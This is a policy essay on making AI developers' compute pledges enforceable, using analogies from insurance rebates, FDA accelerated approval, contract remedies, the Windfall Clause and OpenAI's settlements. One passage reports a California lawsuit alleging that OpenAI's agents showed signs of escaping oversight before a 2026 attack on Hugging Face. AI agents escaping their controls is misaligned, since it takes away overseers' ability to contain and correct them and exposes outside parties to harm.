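The formula, the public filing and the automatic refund could all work for compute pledges. The filing would need uniform definitions of a chip-hour and of total capacity, and no existing body has decades of experience collecting such figures. The rounding rule would also have to change. Rounding 79.95% up to 80% spares an insurer a trivial sum, but rounding 1.95% up to 2% would spare a developer that pledged 2% a fortieth of its pledge, or $5 million a year on a $10 billion compute budget.

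To deter a developer from breaking its pledge, the refund would have to be much larger than the shortfall. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of compute owes 2% of it and delivers 1.6%. Under the insurers' model, it would refund the $40 million difference. If each dollar of compute is worth three dollars to its research, the compute it kept is worth $120 million, so it would rather pay the refund than deliver the compute.

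It would also have to come sooner than insurers' rebates, which are due by the end of September for the previous year. A customer who overpaid in January may wait 21 months.

CMS has a harsher remedy for Medicare's private plans, which have had their own minimum ratio since 2014. CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report* lists suspensions that stop plans from enrolling new members because of their loss ratios. A ban on new customers would worry a developer more than a refund at cost, and a regulator could impose it within the same quarter.

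The way exemptions are granted is also worth copying. HHS may lower the 80% minimum in a state if the minimum would destabilise the market for individual cover, but an insurer can't lower it for itself. Under a similar rule, a developer that wanted to reduce its compute commitment would have to persuade a regulator, instead of invoking a "business need" clause that it had written.

The biggest difference from a compute pledge is that insurers pay most claims to outsiders. A hospital sends an invoice, the insurer's bank records the payment, and a patient with an unpaid bill complains. A developer that runs forecasts on its own chips pays nobody, so there is no invoice to compare with its filing. Premiums are also easier to verify than a developer's total computing capacity, because there are records of customers' payments.

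The same problem increasingly arises with insurers, because some own the clinics they pay. An insurer could overpay its own clinic, count the money as claims and keep the profit within the group. In October 2026 CMS proposed that Medicare's private plans disclose in their directories which providers they or their affiliates own, according to The Legal 500's *CMS Issues Proposed Rule Implementing CAA Medicare Provisions* (2026). A developer that does its own public-interest analysis is in the position of an insurer that pays only its own hospital. If the developer instead delivered the compute to a ministry that metered what it received, there would again be an outside party with records to check.

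## Research that drug makers owe after early approval

Some American drug companies owe the government research instead of money. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the part of HHS that approves medicines, lets them sell certain drugs on early evidence if they promise to finish testing the drugs afterwards. Like a developer that has pledged compute, they have to do expensive work after they have got what they wanted.

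The FDA created this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It is only for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company must show that its drug improves an early sign, such as the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. It then owes the FDA a confirmatory trial that measures the benefit itself. The drug gets ordinary approval if the trial succeeds, but the FDA can withdraw it if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently.

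Patients can gain a lot from this bargain. Merck credits it with making the cancer drug Keytruda available about three years sooner, as Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond report in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026). But companies have often been slow to do the research they owe in return.

### How often the trials ran late

In 2022 the HHS inspector general, who audits the FDA, reported on the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre granted between 1992 and 2021 (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Companies still had trials to finish for 104 of them. For 35 of the 104, or 34%, at least one trial was past its original planned completion date. Four were more than five years late, including one that was nearly 12 years late.

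Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind those 35 approvals. Some of the drugs may work well, but nobody had confirmed that they did.

The 34% probably understates how often companies missed their dates. It leaves out trials that finished late, and the 104 include trials that weren't due yet. In 2023 RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported on a study that found about half of confirmatory studies were late.

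Some companies never ran the confirmatory trial. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), by the consultancy Precision AQ, covers 291 approvals up to December 2025. Trials had confirmed the benefit for 60% of them, 26% were still awaiting confirmation, and companies or the FDA had withdrawn 14%. The consultancy found details for 37 of the withdrawals, and in about ten of those nobody had conducted a confirmatory trial.

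When the FDA asked companies to withdraw a drug, they did so voluntarily in 92% of cases, and only three companies ever appealed. The threat of withdrawal therefore works fairly well once the evidence is available, but it does much less to make companies produce that evidence on time.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

One of the three appeals concerned Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial with 463 women. Of those who received the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The trial wasn't designed to test whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial to test that.

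The second trial had already begun in 2009, but approval made it much harder to finish. Women who joined might get the placebo, when they could get the drug from their doctors instead. According to FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022), only 391 of the 1,708 participants were American, and most of those had enrolled before the approval. About 60% of participants came from Russia and Ukraine. Pink Sheet's *AMAG's Makena* reports that some of the FDA's outside advisers later thought the drug had reached the market too soon for this reason.

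The trial was due in 2016, but the deadline slipped by two years, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*. In March 2019 the drug's owner announced that the trial had failed. Premature births were about as common with Makena (23%) as with the placebo (22%), and so were deaths and serious complications among newborns (5.4% and 5.2%).

Makena stayed on the market for another four years. In October 2019 the FDA's advisers agreed unanimously that the trial hadn't confirmed a benefit, but voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing. At that hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 the new owner, Covis, offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily, but wanted time for current patients to finish their courses and for its stock to run out. *FDA withdraws pre-term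 birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the FDA refused. The agency withdrew its approval that April.

| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| On sale until the trial's results | February 2011 to March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| Results to the FDA's proposal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 1 year 7 months |
| Proposal to hearing | October 2020 to October 2022 | 2 years |
| Hearing to withdrawal | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months |

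The trial's delay accounts for only about three of Makena's twelve years on sale. Even if the results had arrived in 2016, a four-year withdrawal process would have kept the drug on sale until 2020.

The approval passed through five companies in that time, but the duty to run the trial remained because the FDA had attached it to the approval. A compute duty should likewise attach to the model or the chips, so that a developer can't shed it in a merger.

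### Why the threat of removal worked badly

Makena was the only drug approved to reduce the risk of premature birth, so withdrawing it meant leaving women at risk with no approved treatment. A regulator will hesitate to do that, and it would probably also hesitate to take an AI model away from hospitals and businesses because its developer had not delivered forecasts it owed a ministry. Under the test for a binding pledge, withdrawal is a large penalty that is unlikely to be imposed.

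The penalty also does little to deter a company that doubts its own drug. A company with a good drug wants to finish its trial, because success brings ordinary approval. If the drug doesn't work, finishing the trial will end its sales, so the company makes more money by delaying. If such a drug earns $10 million a month, a company that finishes three years late earns an extra $360 million before losing the approval it would have lost anyway. Daniel Aaron, a legal scholar whom Craven interviewed, made a similar point about the end of the Makena case, where he thought Covis was buying time to sell its stock of the drug.

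AI developers would have even more to gain from delay than drug makers do. A model may be out of date within a year, so if withdrawing permission to sell it took 30 months, a developer could break its pledge and lose that permission only after customers had stopped buying the model.

Approval also made the promised trial of Makena harder to carry out, because it drove away the patients the trial needed. A popular model would likewise make a compute pledge harder to keep, because customers would want the chips that the developer had promised to the ministry. Selling them that compute could be tempting, given Anthropic's revenue of nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers.

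### The December 2022 reform

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, after the FDA approved a $56,000-a-year Alzheimer's drug that its advisers had voted against. Some companies hadn't enrolled any patients, or even settled on a trial plan, more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*.

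The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants a drug early approval, or within a set time afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets and milestones for the trial (FDA Law Blog, *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough*, 2025). Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

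Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe guidance in which the FDA explains what "under way" means, so that a company can't satisfy the first rule with just a plan and a press release. The company must have a realistic completion date, show progress towards it, and have started enrolling patients. Enrolment is probably the hardest of these to fake. For a compute pledge, the equivalent of enrolment would be compute hours that a ministry has already used.

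### What had changed by 2026

Most companies now seem to start their confirmatory trials in time. Ten of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory trial under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

However, many companies did this before the law required it. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 that the FDA later converted or withdrew. In 100 of them, or 75%, the trial had begun by approval. At the same rate, the chance of seeing at least ten out of 11 would still be about one in five. The two groups also cover different kinds of drugs, so the 2023 result is encouraging but weak evidence that the reform worked.

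Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA data on cancer drugs, in which conversion to ordinary approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running at the time of early approval and 4.9 years when it began afterwards. Some of the gap may exist because companies with more money or better drugs start sooner.

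Withdrawal has become faster too, at least in the only contested case so far. The FDA took seven months to remove the cancer drug Pepaxto under its new powers, compared with 30 for Makena under the old procedure. But the old procedure could evidently be quick when the FDA pushed it, since ending Avastin's approval for breast cancer in 2011 took only 11 months.

Late trials remain common. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue research requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, and seven were more than a year late. The inspector general's 2022 report found 35, but it counted approvals rather than individual requirements, so the two figures don't show how much lateness has fallen. The FDA could settle the question with the reports it now receives twice a year. Its public *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY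 2025* mentions those reports but doesn't give the number of late trials.

The FDA also grants exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity, a drug for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, before the confirmatory trial had begun. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that the company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive with the approval. A small AI developer could similarly argue that it can't spare any chips until it earns money from its model, although a duty set as a percentage of its compute would require few of them.

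### Work before permission

An obligation that a company must meet first is much harder to escape than one that falls due later. A drug maker loses money while approval is delayed, and the regulator only has to wait. Once the drug is approved, the company earns money during any delay in the research, and the regulator has to withdraw a drug that patients are taking.

Even so, the 2022 rule might not have changed much for Makena, whose trial began two years before approval but did not finish until 2018. Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine whom Craven also interviewed, thought the reform would make such delays less likely. Aaron was less sure, because the FDA could still accept weak evidence when the need was great. Requiring only that trials be under way is a compromise, since requiring finished trials would eliminate early approval.

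A compute rule could require finished work, because a ministry can receive a month of forecasts in a month. The rule could require a developer to show, before releasing a new model, that public bodies had received 2% of its compute in each of the previous 13 weeks. If the rule set only a total for the quarter, a developer could provide nothing for most of that time and make up the shortfall just before the release, when the forecasts might be useless. A missed week should therefore restart the 13-week count.

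This would make breaking the pledge very expensive. In the earlier example, a developer with a $10 billion compute budget would gain $150 million by keeping a quarter's worth of the 2%. Suppose its new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month (an invented figure). Restarting the 13 weeks would then cost the developer about $3 billion. Even with only a one-in-ten chance of being caught and refused, the expected loss would be $300 million, twice the gain.

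The rule would also apply each time a developer releases a model. A drug maker needs approval only once for each use of its drug and can then put off the research it owes, but a developer that wants to release another model in six months would have to keep providing the compute it pledged.

But a release rule wouldn't cover models that the developer keeps for its own research, where race pressure is strongest. The regulator could also require the developer to deliver the analysis before starting a large training run. This would be harder to police than a release rule because the start of a training run isn't public, so the regulator would need reports from the developer or its cloud providers.

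The regulator also has to be willing to refuse approval. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 drugs and found three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisers. Two are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is late. A government that fears losing an AI race might be as reluctant to delay a model over missing forecasts. Experts quoted in Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* want the FDA to explain publicly whenever it doesn't require a trial to be under way, and an AI regulator could be required to do the same for every exemption.

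### No licence to withhold

The FDA can set these conditions because a company can't lawfully sell a new drug without its approval. AI developers in the United States don't need a general licence to train or release a model, so regulators have no equivalent approval to withhold. Existing laws on frontier AI mainly require disclosure. To use the FDA's approach, Congress would first have to create a licence, which is a far bigger step than reserving 2% of a company's compute.

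A general licence would also let officials block a model for other reasons, including dislike of the company that made it. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency to grant permission as soon as the metered hours were complete, without judging the model itself. Without a general licence, the government would have to attach the condition to permissions and benefits it already controls, such as export licences for AI chips or its own contracts.

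Companies can sometimes avoid a duty even when it is a condition of a licence. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025, which found that only a little over a quarter were accelerated. The FDA gave many of the others regular approval on similar early evidence, so their makers did not have to run the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. An AI law would need a firm definition of a new model, or a developer could avoid the duty by releasing its next model as an update to the last.

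## Contracts, settlements and published promises

A developer can bind itself by contract without waiting for Congress to create a licence. A court will normally enforce a promise if the developer made it to a particular person or body, got something in return, and stated it in terms definite enough for a judge to tell whether the developer kept it. OpenAI's 20% pledge met none of these conditions.

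Consideration, the legal term for what is given in return for a promise, needn't be worth much. A health ministry could pay a small fee, or agree to tell the developer how each forecast turned out. Without consideration, the pledge is only a promised gift, which courts usually won't enforce. The main exception is promissory estoppel, under which a court can hold somebody to a promise that another person foreseeably relied on. thezvi quotes Leike telling The New Yorker that the 20% pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". A researcher who turned down another job because of the pledge might have had a claim, though probably for lost pay rather than the promised compute.

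American courts treat charities more generously than other recipients of promises and almost always enforce pledges to them. A developer that promises compute to a named university therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises it to the public in a blog post.

The contract also has to give somebody the right to sue. Usually only the parties have that right, but they can extend it to others whom the contract is meant to benefit. A foundation could sign a contract that gives each of ten ministries its own right to sue. To buy its way out, like the seller in Schelling's house bet, a developer would then have to pay off all ten.

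### What a court would order

Suppose the developer in the opening example keeps the $200 million of compute it owes for a year, and that compute is worth $600 million to its own research. The ministry sues and wins. The usual remedy is damages, a sum meant to put the ministry where it would have been if the developer had delivered.

The result depends on how the contract defines what the developer owes. If it owes chip-hours, the court may award what those hours cost, leaving the developer with a net gain of $400 million even if it is certain to lose the case. If it owes tokens from a named model, the natural measure of damages is the price of buying them. At Anthropic's average of nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute, that would be about $1.4 billion. With a one in two chance of losing, the developer would then expect to pay $700 million, slightly more than it gained. But the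 ministry would have to show that it would have used all those tokens and could not have bought an equivalent service from a rival for less.

Money is also a poor substitute for compute when compute is scarce. If every developer is rationing its best model, a ministry that can pay still has to wait for access. A forecast that arrives late is of little use, and it is hard to prove the value of a policy report that the developer never wrote.

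The ministry would probably prefer specific performance, an order to deliver what the contract promised. Courts grant it mainly when the buyer can't purchase a replacement, so a shortage of compute would help the ministry's case. Petrol, like chip-hours, is normally interchangeable, but during the 1973 oil crisis an English judge ordered a supplier to keep delivering it to a chain of filling stations because the chain had nowhere else to get it.

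However, judges have discretion to refuse. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, notes that a court won't order a company to break its contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A developer could exploit this by leasing the ministry's chips to a bank before the hearing. The post raises the question of whether wide publicity for a pledge would make it harder for the third party to claim ignorance. It probably would, which is a reason to publish the contract. Rules enforced by the hardware itself, such as those discussed for treaties in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), could make a court order unnecessary if they worked.

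The parties can instead agree on the damages in advance, so that the ministry does not have to prove its loss. However, a court might refuse to enforce the $1.2 billion that the penalty test requires. American courts generally require agreed damages to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. English courts will not enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in the contract. The $1.2 billion looks a lot like a penalty under both rules, because it is set at six times the value of the missing compute to offset the developer's even chance of escaping.

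It would be safer for the contract to state that the developer owes its published price for every token it fails to provide, because a judge can recognise that price as an estimate of the loss. A legislature could also authorise larger sums. Delaware changed its corporation law to allow clauses that make a buyer who abandons a merger pay for the premium shareholders lost, after a judge there cast doubt on such clauses in 2023.

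### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest design for an advance pledge by AI companies. A company that signed would have to give away part of its profits if AI ever made it extraordinarily rich. The pledge is for money rather than compute, but the report addresses many of the legal problems that a compute pledge would raise.

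The amount owed depends on the company's annual profits before tax, as a share of the world's total economic output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in that bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would owe about a tenth of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues, who call the rates illustrative, found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

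The 1% rate is meant to get signatories used to paying before they owe large sums. A company that has made small payments for years will struggle to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the charities that receive the money can learn to manage it. A compute contract could likewise start with a small delivery in its first month.

The paper also estimates what signing would cost. Its example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and so owes $488 billion a year from then on. If the company has a 1% chance of reaching those earnings, and each year's payment is valued at 10% less than the previous year's, the expected cost today is $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. The usual way of discounting at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year of delay, gives nearly $1.1 billion.

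Much of the legal argument depends on the low expected cost. Directors of a Delaware corporation may donate its money if the gift is reasonable, and the state's courts have used the tax code's limit on deductible gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A gift of $488 billion might well exceed that limit. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the decision by the cost directors could expect when they signed, as they do with stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when it was a small company, and they eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion.

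A compute pledge couldn't rely on this argument, because it would cost money from the first quarter, but it may not need the argument. Two per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 was about 1% of its revenue, and directors could defend spending that much to earn goodwill with governments.

The report's analysis of later challenges applies better to compute contracts. A shareholder who objects would normally have three years from signing to sue in Delaware, because each payment under an existing contract doesn't count as a new wrong. Even if the shareholder sued in time, a court would be very unlikely to cancel the rights of a recipient that had done nothing improper. A developer that signs a ten-year compute contract therefore couldn't rely on a shareholder lawsuit to release it in year six.

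#### How a signatory could escape

O'Keefe and colleagues consider how a company might evade its commitment. Because a company could book its profits in a subsidiary, they would bind the parent and count the whole group's earnings. A company could also sell its best AI to one that hadn't signed, but they argue that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

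The brackets apply to each year separately, which weakens that reply. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that receives $2 trillion in one year owes $209 billion. If it receives the same price in two yearly instalments of $1 trillion, it owes a total of $18 billion. The obligation should depend on total profits over several years.

A company can also keep its profits low by spending heavily on equipment, a risk the paper mentions. An AI developer in a race would do this anyway. It could spend every dollar it earned on chips and owe nothing under a profit pledge until the race was over. Governments would need the analysis during the race, which is the main reason a profit pledge can't substitute for a compute pledge.

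Contract law offers little help if the signatory refuses to pay. The remedies post describes a company that can either pay what it owes or default and risk a court ordering it to pay that amount plus legal fees. Default is nearly always cheaper. In the terms of the penalty test, F is barely larger than V, so the promise holds only if punishment is almost certain. The post suggests, among other things, letting a panel of experts set the damages, because a judge might dismiss a future AI windfall as "remote speculation". The post acknowledges that the developer would try to fill the panel with sceptics.

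A company rich enough to owe the money would also be among the most powerful organisations on earth. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could outspend its opponents in court or bribe and threaten officials. They suggest requiring the company to pay the recipients' legal fees and to give them access to any AI that would give it an advantage in the lawsuit. A compute contract should probably include the same right of access, since a ministry suing its AI supplier could otherwise have to prepare its case with a worse model than the defendant's. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause at all.

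### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project cared enough about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This could have meant giving a rival the use of all OpenAI's chips, a much larger commitment than 2% of compute.

In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating a large investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, according to the New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that it existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember this.

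Amodei said that 80% of the charter "was just betrayed". That may overstate the effect, because OpenAI could still assist a rival without merging with it. But the two promises had very different legal force. Microsoft had paid for a specific right and could go to court over it, while no rival had paid for the charter's promise or could have sued to enforce it. The charter also let OpenAI decide when another project was close enough and safe enough to deserve help.

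Any deal the developer signs with an investor, a cloud provider or a big customer could stop it delivering the compute it pledged. The ministry should therefore sign its contract with the developer first, and that contract should forbid the developer to sign anything that would prevent delivery. A later investor who knew about the contract and persuaded the developer to break it could then be liable to the ministry.

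### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI made more enforceable promises in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring. Both supervise nonprofits, and a nonprofit had always controlled OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the plan, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

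Most of the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California concern control of the company. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company will use the principles in OpenAI's charter. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the charter, but neither the Delaware nor the California document specifies when OpenAI would have to help a rival.

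One paragraph of California's memorandum comes close to a compute pledge. It requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including AI models and the interfaces for using them. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The paragraph doesn't specify a number of chips, tokens or hours, but the board could. If the board decided that the mission reasonably required 2% of the company's compute for public forecasting, the company would be contractually obliged to provide it.

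The nonprofit's board has little reason to demand chips from the company, because most of its members also direct the company. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, reports that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. The second of the other two joined in September 2026, weeks before the deadline in the memorandum.

The nonprofit could also give the right away. The company can't end the resources agreement without the nonprofit's written consent, but the nonprofit doesn't have to notify the attorney general before consenting. It does have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, weaker voting rights or a headquarters outside California. Requiring the same notice before it agrees to end the resources agreement would have made the right harder to give away.

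The public can't enforce these commitments directly. The memorandum is between OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither party can terminate it alone. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*. But California's memorandum sets no penalty, so a judge would have to put a value on any breach.

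The quarterly meetings under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general may be more useful than the threat of a lawsuit. Senior people from OpenAI must be available to him every quarter, and the company must supply timely information about its operations. He could ask each time how much compute the nonprofit had requested and received. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which could include the same figures.

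### Comcast and NBCUniversal, 2011 to 2018

American regulators have long experience with promises companies make to get a deal approved. In January 2011 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Justice Department let Comcast, the largest US cable company, take control of the broadcaster NBCUniversal in return for accepting a long list of conditions, most of them for seven years.

Several of the conditions on Comcast's takeover of NBC Universal resemble a pledge of capacity to the public. Comcast had to offer internet access for $9.95 a month to poor families with schoolchildren, and a basic connection for $49.95 a month to customers who didn't want television. NBC's and Telemundo's own stations had to broadcast 1,000 extra hours of local news and information a year. Other conditions protected competitors, for example by letting online video services take Comcast to arbitration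 over access to NBC's programmes.

Some of these promises were easy to check because they included numbers, but Comcast could still make an offer hard to find. The FCC investigated whether Comcast had marketed the $49.95 connection properly, and in 2012 the company settled by paying $800,000 and extending the offer for a year. The payment was about what 1,300 customers would pay for a year of service. The extension was probably the better remedy, because it gave the public more of what it had missed. Extending a compute pledge would work less well during an AI race, because an hour of compute next year may be a poor replacement for an hour now.

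A vaguer condition led to a longer dispute. If Comcast grouped news channels together in a "neighborhood" on the dial, it had to include independent ones. Bloomberg complained in June 2011 that Comcast had left out its business channel. The companies argued over how many adjacent channels make a neighborhood, and the full FCC didn't settle the matter until September 2013, when more than a third of the condition's seven-year term had passed. A compute contract might expire before a similar dispute was resolved.

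Comcast's cheap internet for poor families was also partly an existing plan presented as a concession. Its chief lobbyist, David Cohen, told the Washington Post in 2012 that he had held the plan back because it might appeal to the FCC's chairman. The families still benefited, and Comcast kept the programme going after its obligation ended, perhaps because it brought in customers. An AI developer would have less commercial reason to keep forecasting epidemics after its obligation ended.

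The FCC's conditions expired in January 2018 and the Justice Department's that September. A fixed end date makes a promise easier for a company to accept, but everyone then knows when the company will be free of it. A compute pledge with a set end date could lapse during the race it was written for, so its end would be better tied to an event, such as a regulator's finding that developers no longer ration their best models.

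### When a published promise becomes enforceable

A developer that signs no contract can still be liable for what it publishes. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The state relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court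 has ruled on the claims.

Deception law deals with false or misleading statements, so it fits a broken pledge imperfectly. A company that means to deliver 20% and later changes its mind hasn't necessarily deceived anybody, but one that never intended to deliver has. Murati's reported remark that OpenAI's commitment had never been realistic would matter a great deal in such a case. Regular reporting makes the law easier to use, because it produces claims about the past, such as "we delivered 2% last quarter", that a prosecutor can prove false.

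Penalties vary widely. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each person misled as a separate violation. At the maximum rate, misleading 480,000 people would bring a penalty of $1.2 billion, the amount needed in the opening example. A company that breaks a promise after settling with a regulator can pay more. In 2012, Facebook settled federal charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

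California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes promises in those frameworks directly enforceable. If a framework promised a share of compute for risk analysis, a shortfall would break the law even if nobody had been misled. But only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Deterring the developer in the opening example would take a penalty 1,200 times as large. Even if a court treated every day of missing compute as a separate violation, the developer would pay at most $365 million for a full year, less than the $600 million it would have gained. The developer could also rewrite its framework, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. And the law covers only catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't apply to a promise to forecast the effects of a benefits bill.

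Securities law becomes relevant once a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do. Investors who sue over a materially false registration statement usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but they can recover only money they have lost. If news broke that a developer had secretly kept the public's 2% of its compute for its own research, its share price might rise, and investors would then have no losses to recover. If the price fell, shareholders would receive the compensation, and the ministry would still not have its forecasts.

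### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer may refuse to sign any of these contracts unless its rivals sign too. It could make a conditional pledge instead, but the contract should state who decides that the condition has been met. Anthropic's current policy leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

The contract also has to cover what happens when one company stops delivering the compute it pledged. If that breach immediately releases the other companies, a single defector can end the arrangement. If the others' obligations stay the same, they are left at a disadvantage. A compromise would give the defector 30 days to catch up, then let the others halve their deliveries until it does.

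*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether racing companies would join a profit pledge. In the model, companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw even after they learn how capable their rivals are. This is encouraging, but a compute pledge takes chips away during the race, whereas a profit pledge costs nothing until a company has won the race. A company that learns it is slightly behind therefore has more reason to want to withdraw from a compute pledge.

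Agreements between competitors also carry an antitrust risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. If every developer agreed to take two percentage points of compute from paying customers when there was already a queue, prices could rise, and those customers could sue for three times their losses.

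The developers could reasonably answer that they would still be producing the same amount of inference and giving some of it to public bodies, whereas a cartel cuts output to raise prices. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint charitable efforts can add social value without harming competition. They also mention an informal club of American companies in the 1960s and 1970s whose members each gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. A joint promise to slow capability research would be harder to defend, because it would directly limit how quickly rivals improve their products.

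Careful drafting can reduce the antitrust risk. The agreement should set a minimum contribution and leave each developer free to give more, set its own prices and decide which of its own work gives up the compute. The developers shouldn't share their capacity figures with each other, because doing so would help them coordinate on price. An auditor could collect the figures and tell each company only whether the others had delivered what they pledged. The companies could also use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask in advance whether it would object.

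Signing separately with a government may not remove the risk entirely. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had each agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the case five months later without taking action, but such an investigation could discourage a developer that was unsure about giving up compute.

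## Putting the pledged resources in someone else's hands

A developer that hands over its chips or money in advance can't decide later to keep them. Under a contract, the developer still has the compute when competition intensifies, and the ministry has to go to court to get it. Once the compute has been transferred to an independent trustee, the developer would have to persuade or sue the trustee to get it back, so delay helps the ministry instead of the developer.

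The developer in the opening example owes $200 million of compute a year, which is worth $600 million to its own research during a race. If it puts each year's amount into a trust on January 1, it has nothing left to divert in February, so the ministry doesn't need a $1.2 billion penalty to protect that year's analysis. But the next January's payment is only a promise, and the developer will be just as tempted to skip it. Protecting four years of analysis this way would take $800 million at the start, or more if the developer's compute is growing.

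### Nuclear reactors and coal mines

Owners of nuclear reactors and coal mines have to pay for an expensive clean-up after the site stops earning money. American regulators made reactor owners set money aside with outsiders, but accepted only a promise to pay from some large coal companies.

In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set a minimum sum for decommissioning each reactor, under its rule 10 CFR 50.75. For a large pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 dollars. The owner adjusts this for changes in the cost of labour (65% of the formula), energy (13%) and burying radioactive waste (22%), which brings it to very roughly half a billion dollars today.

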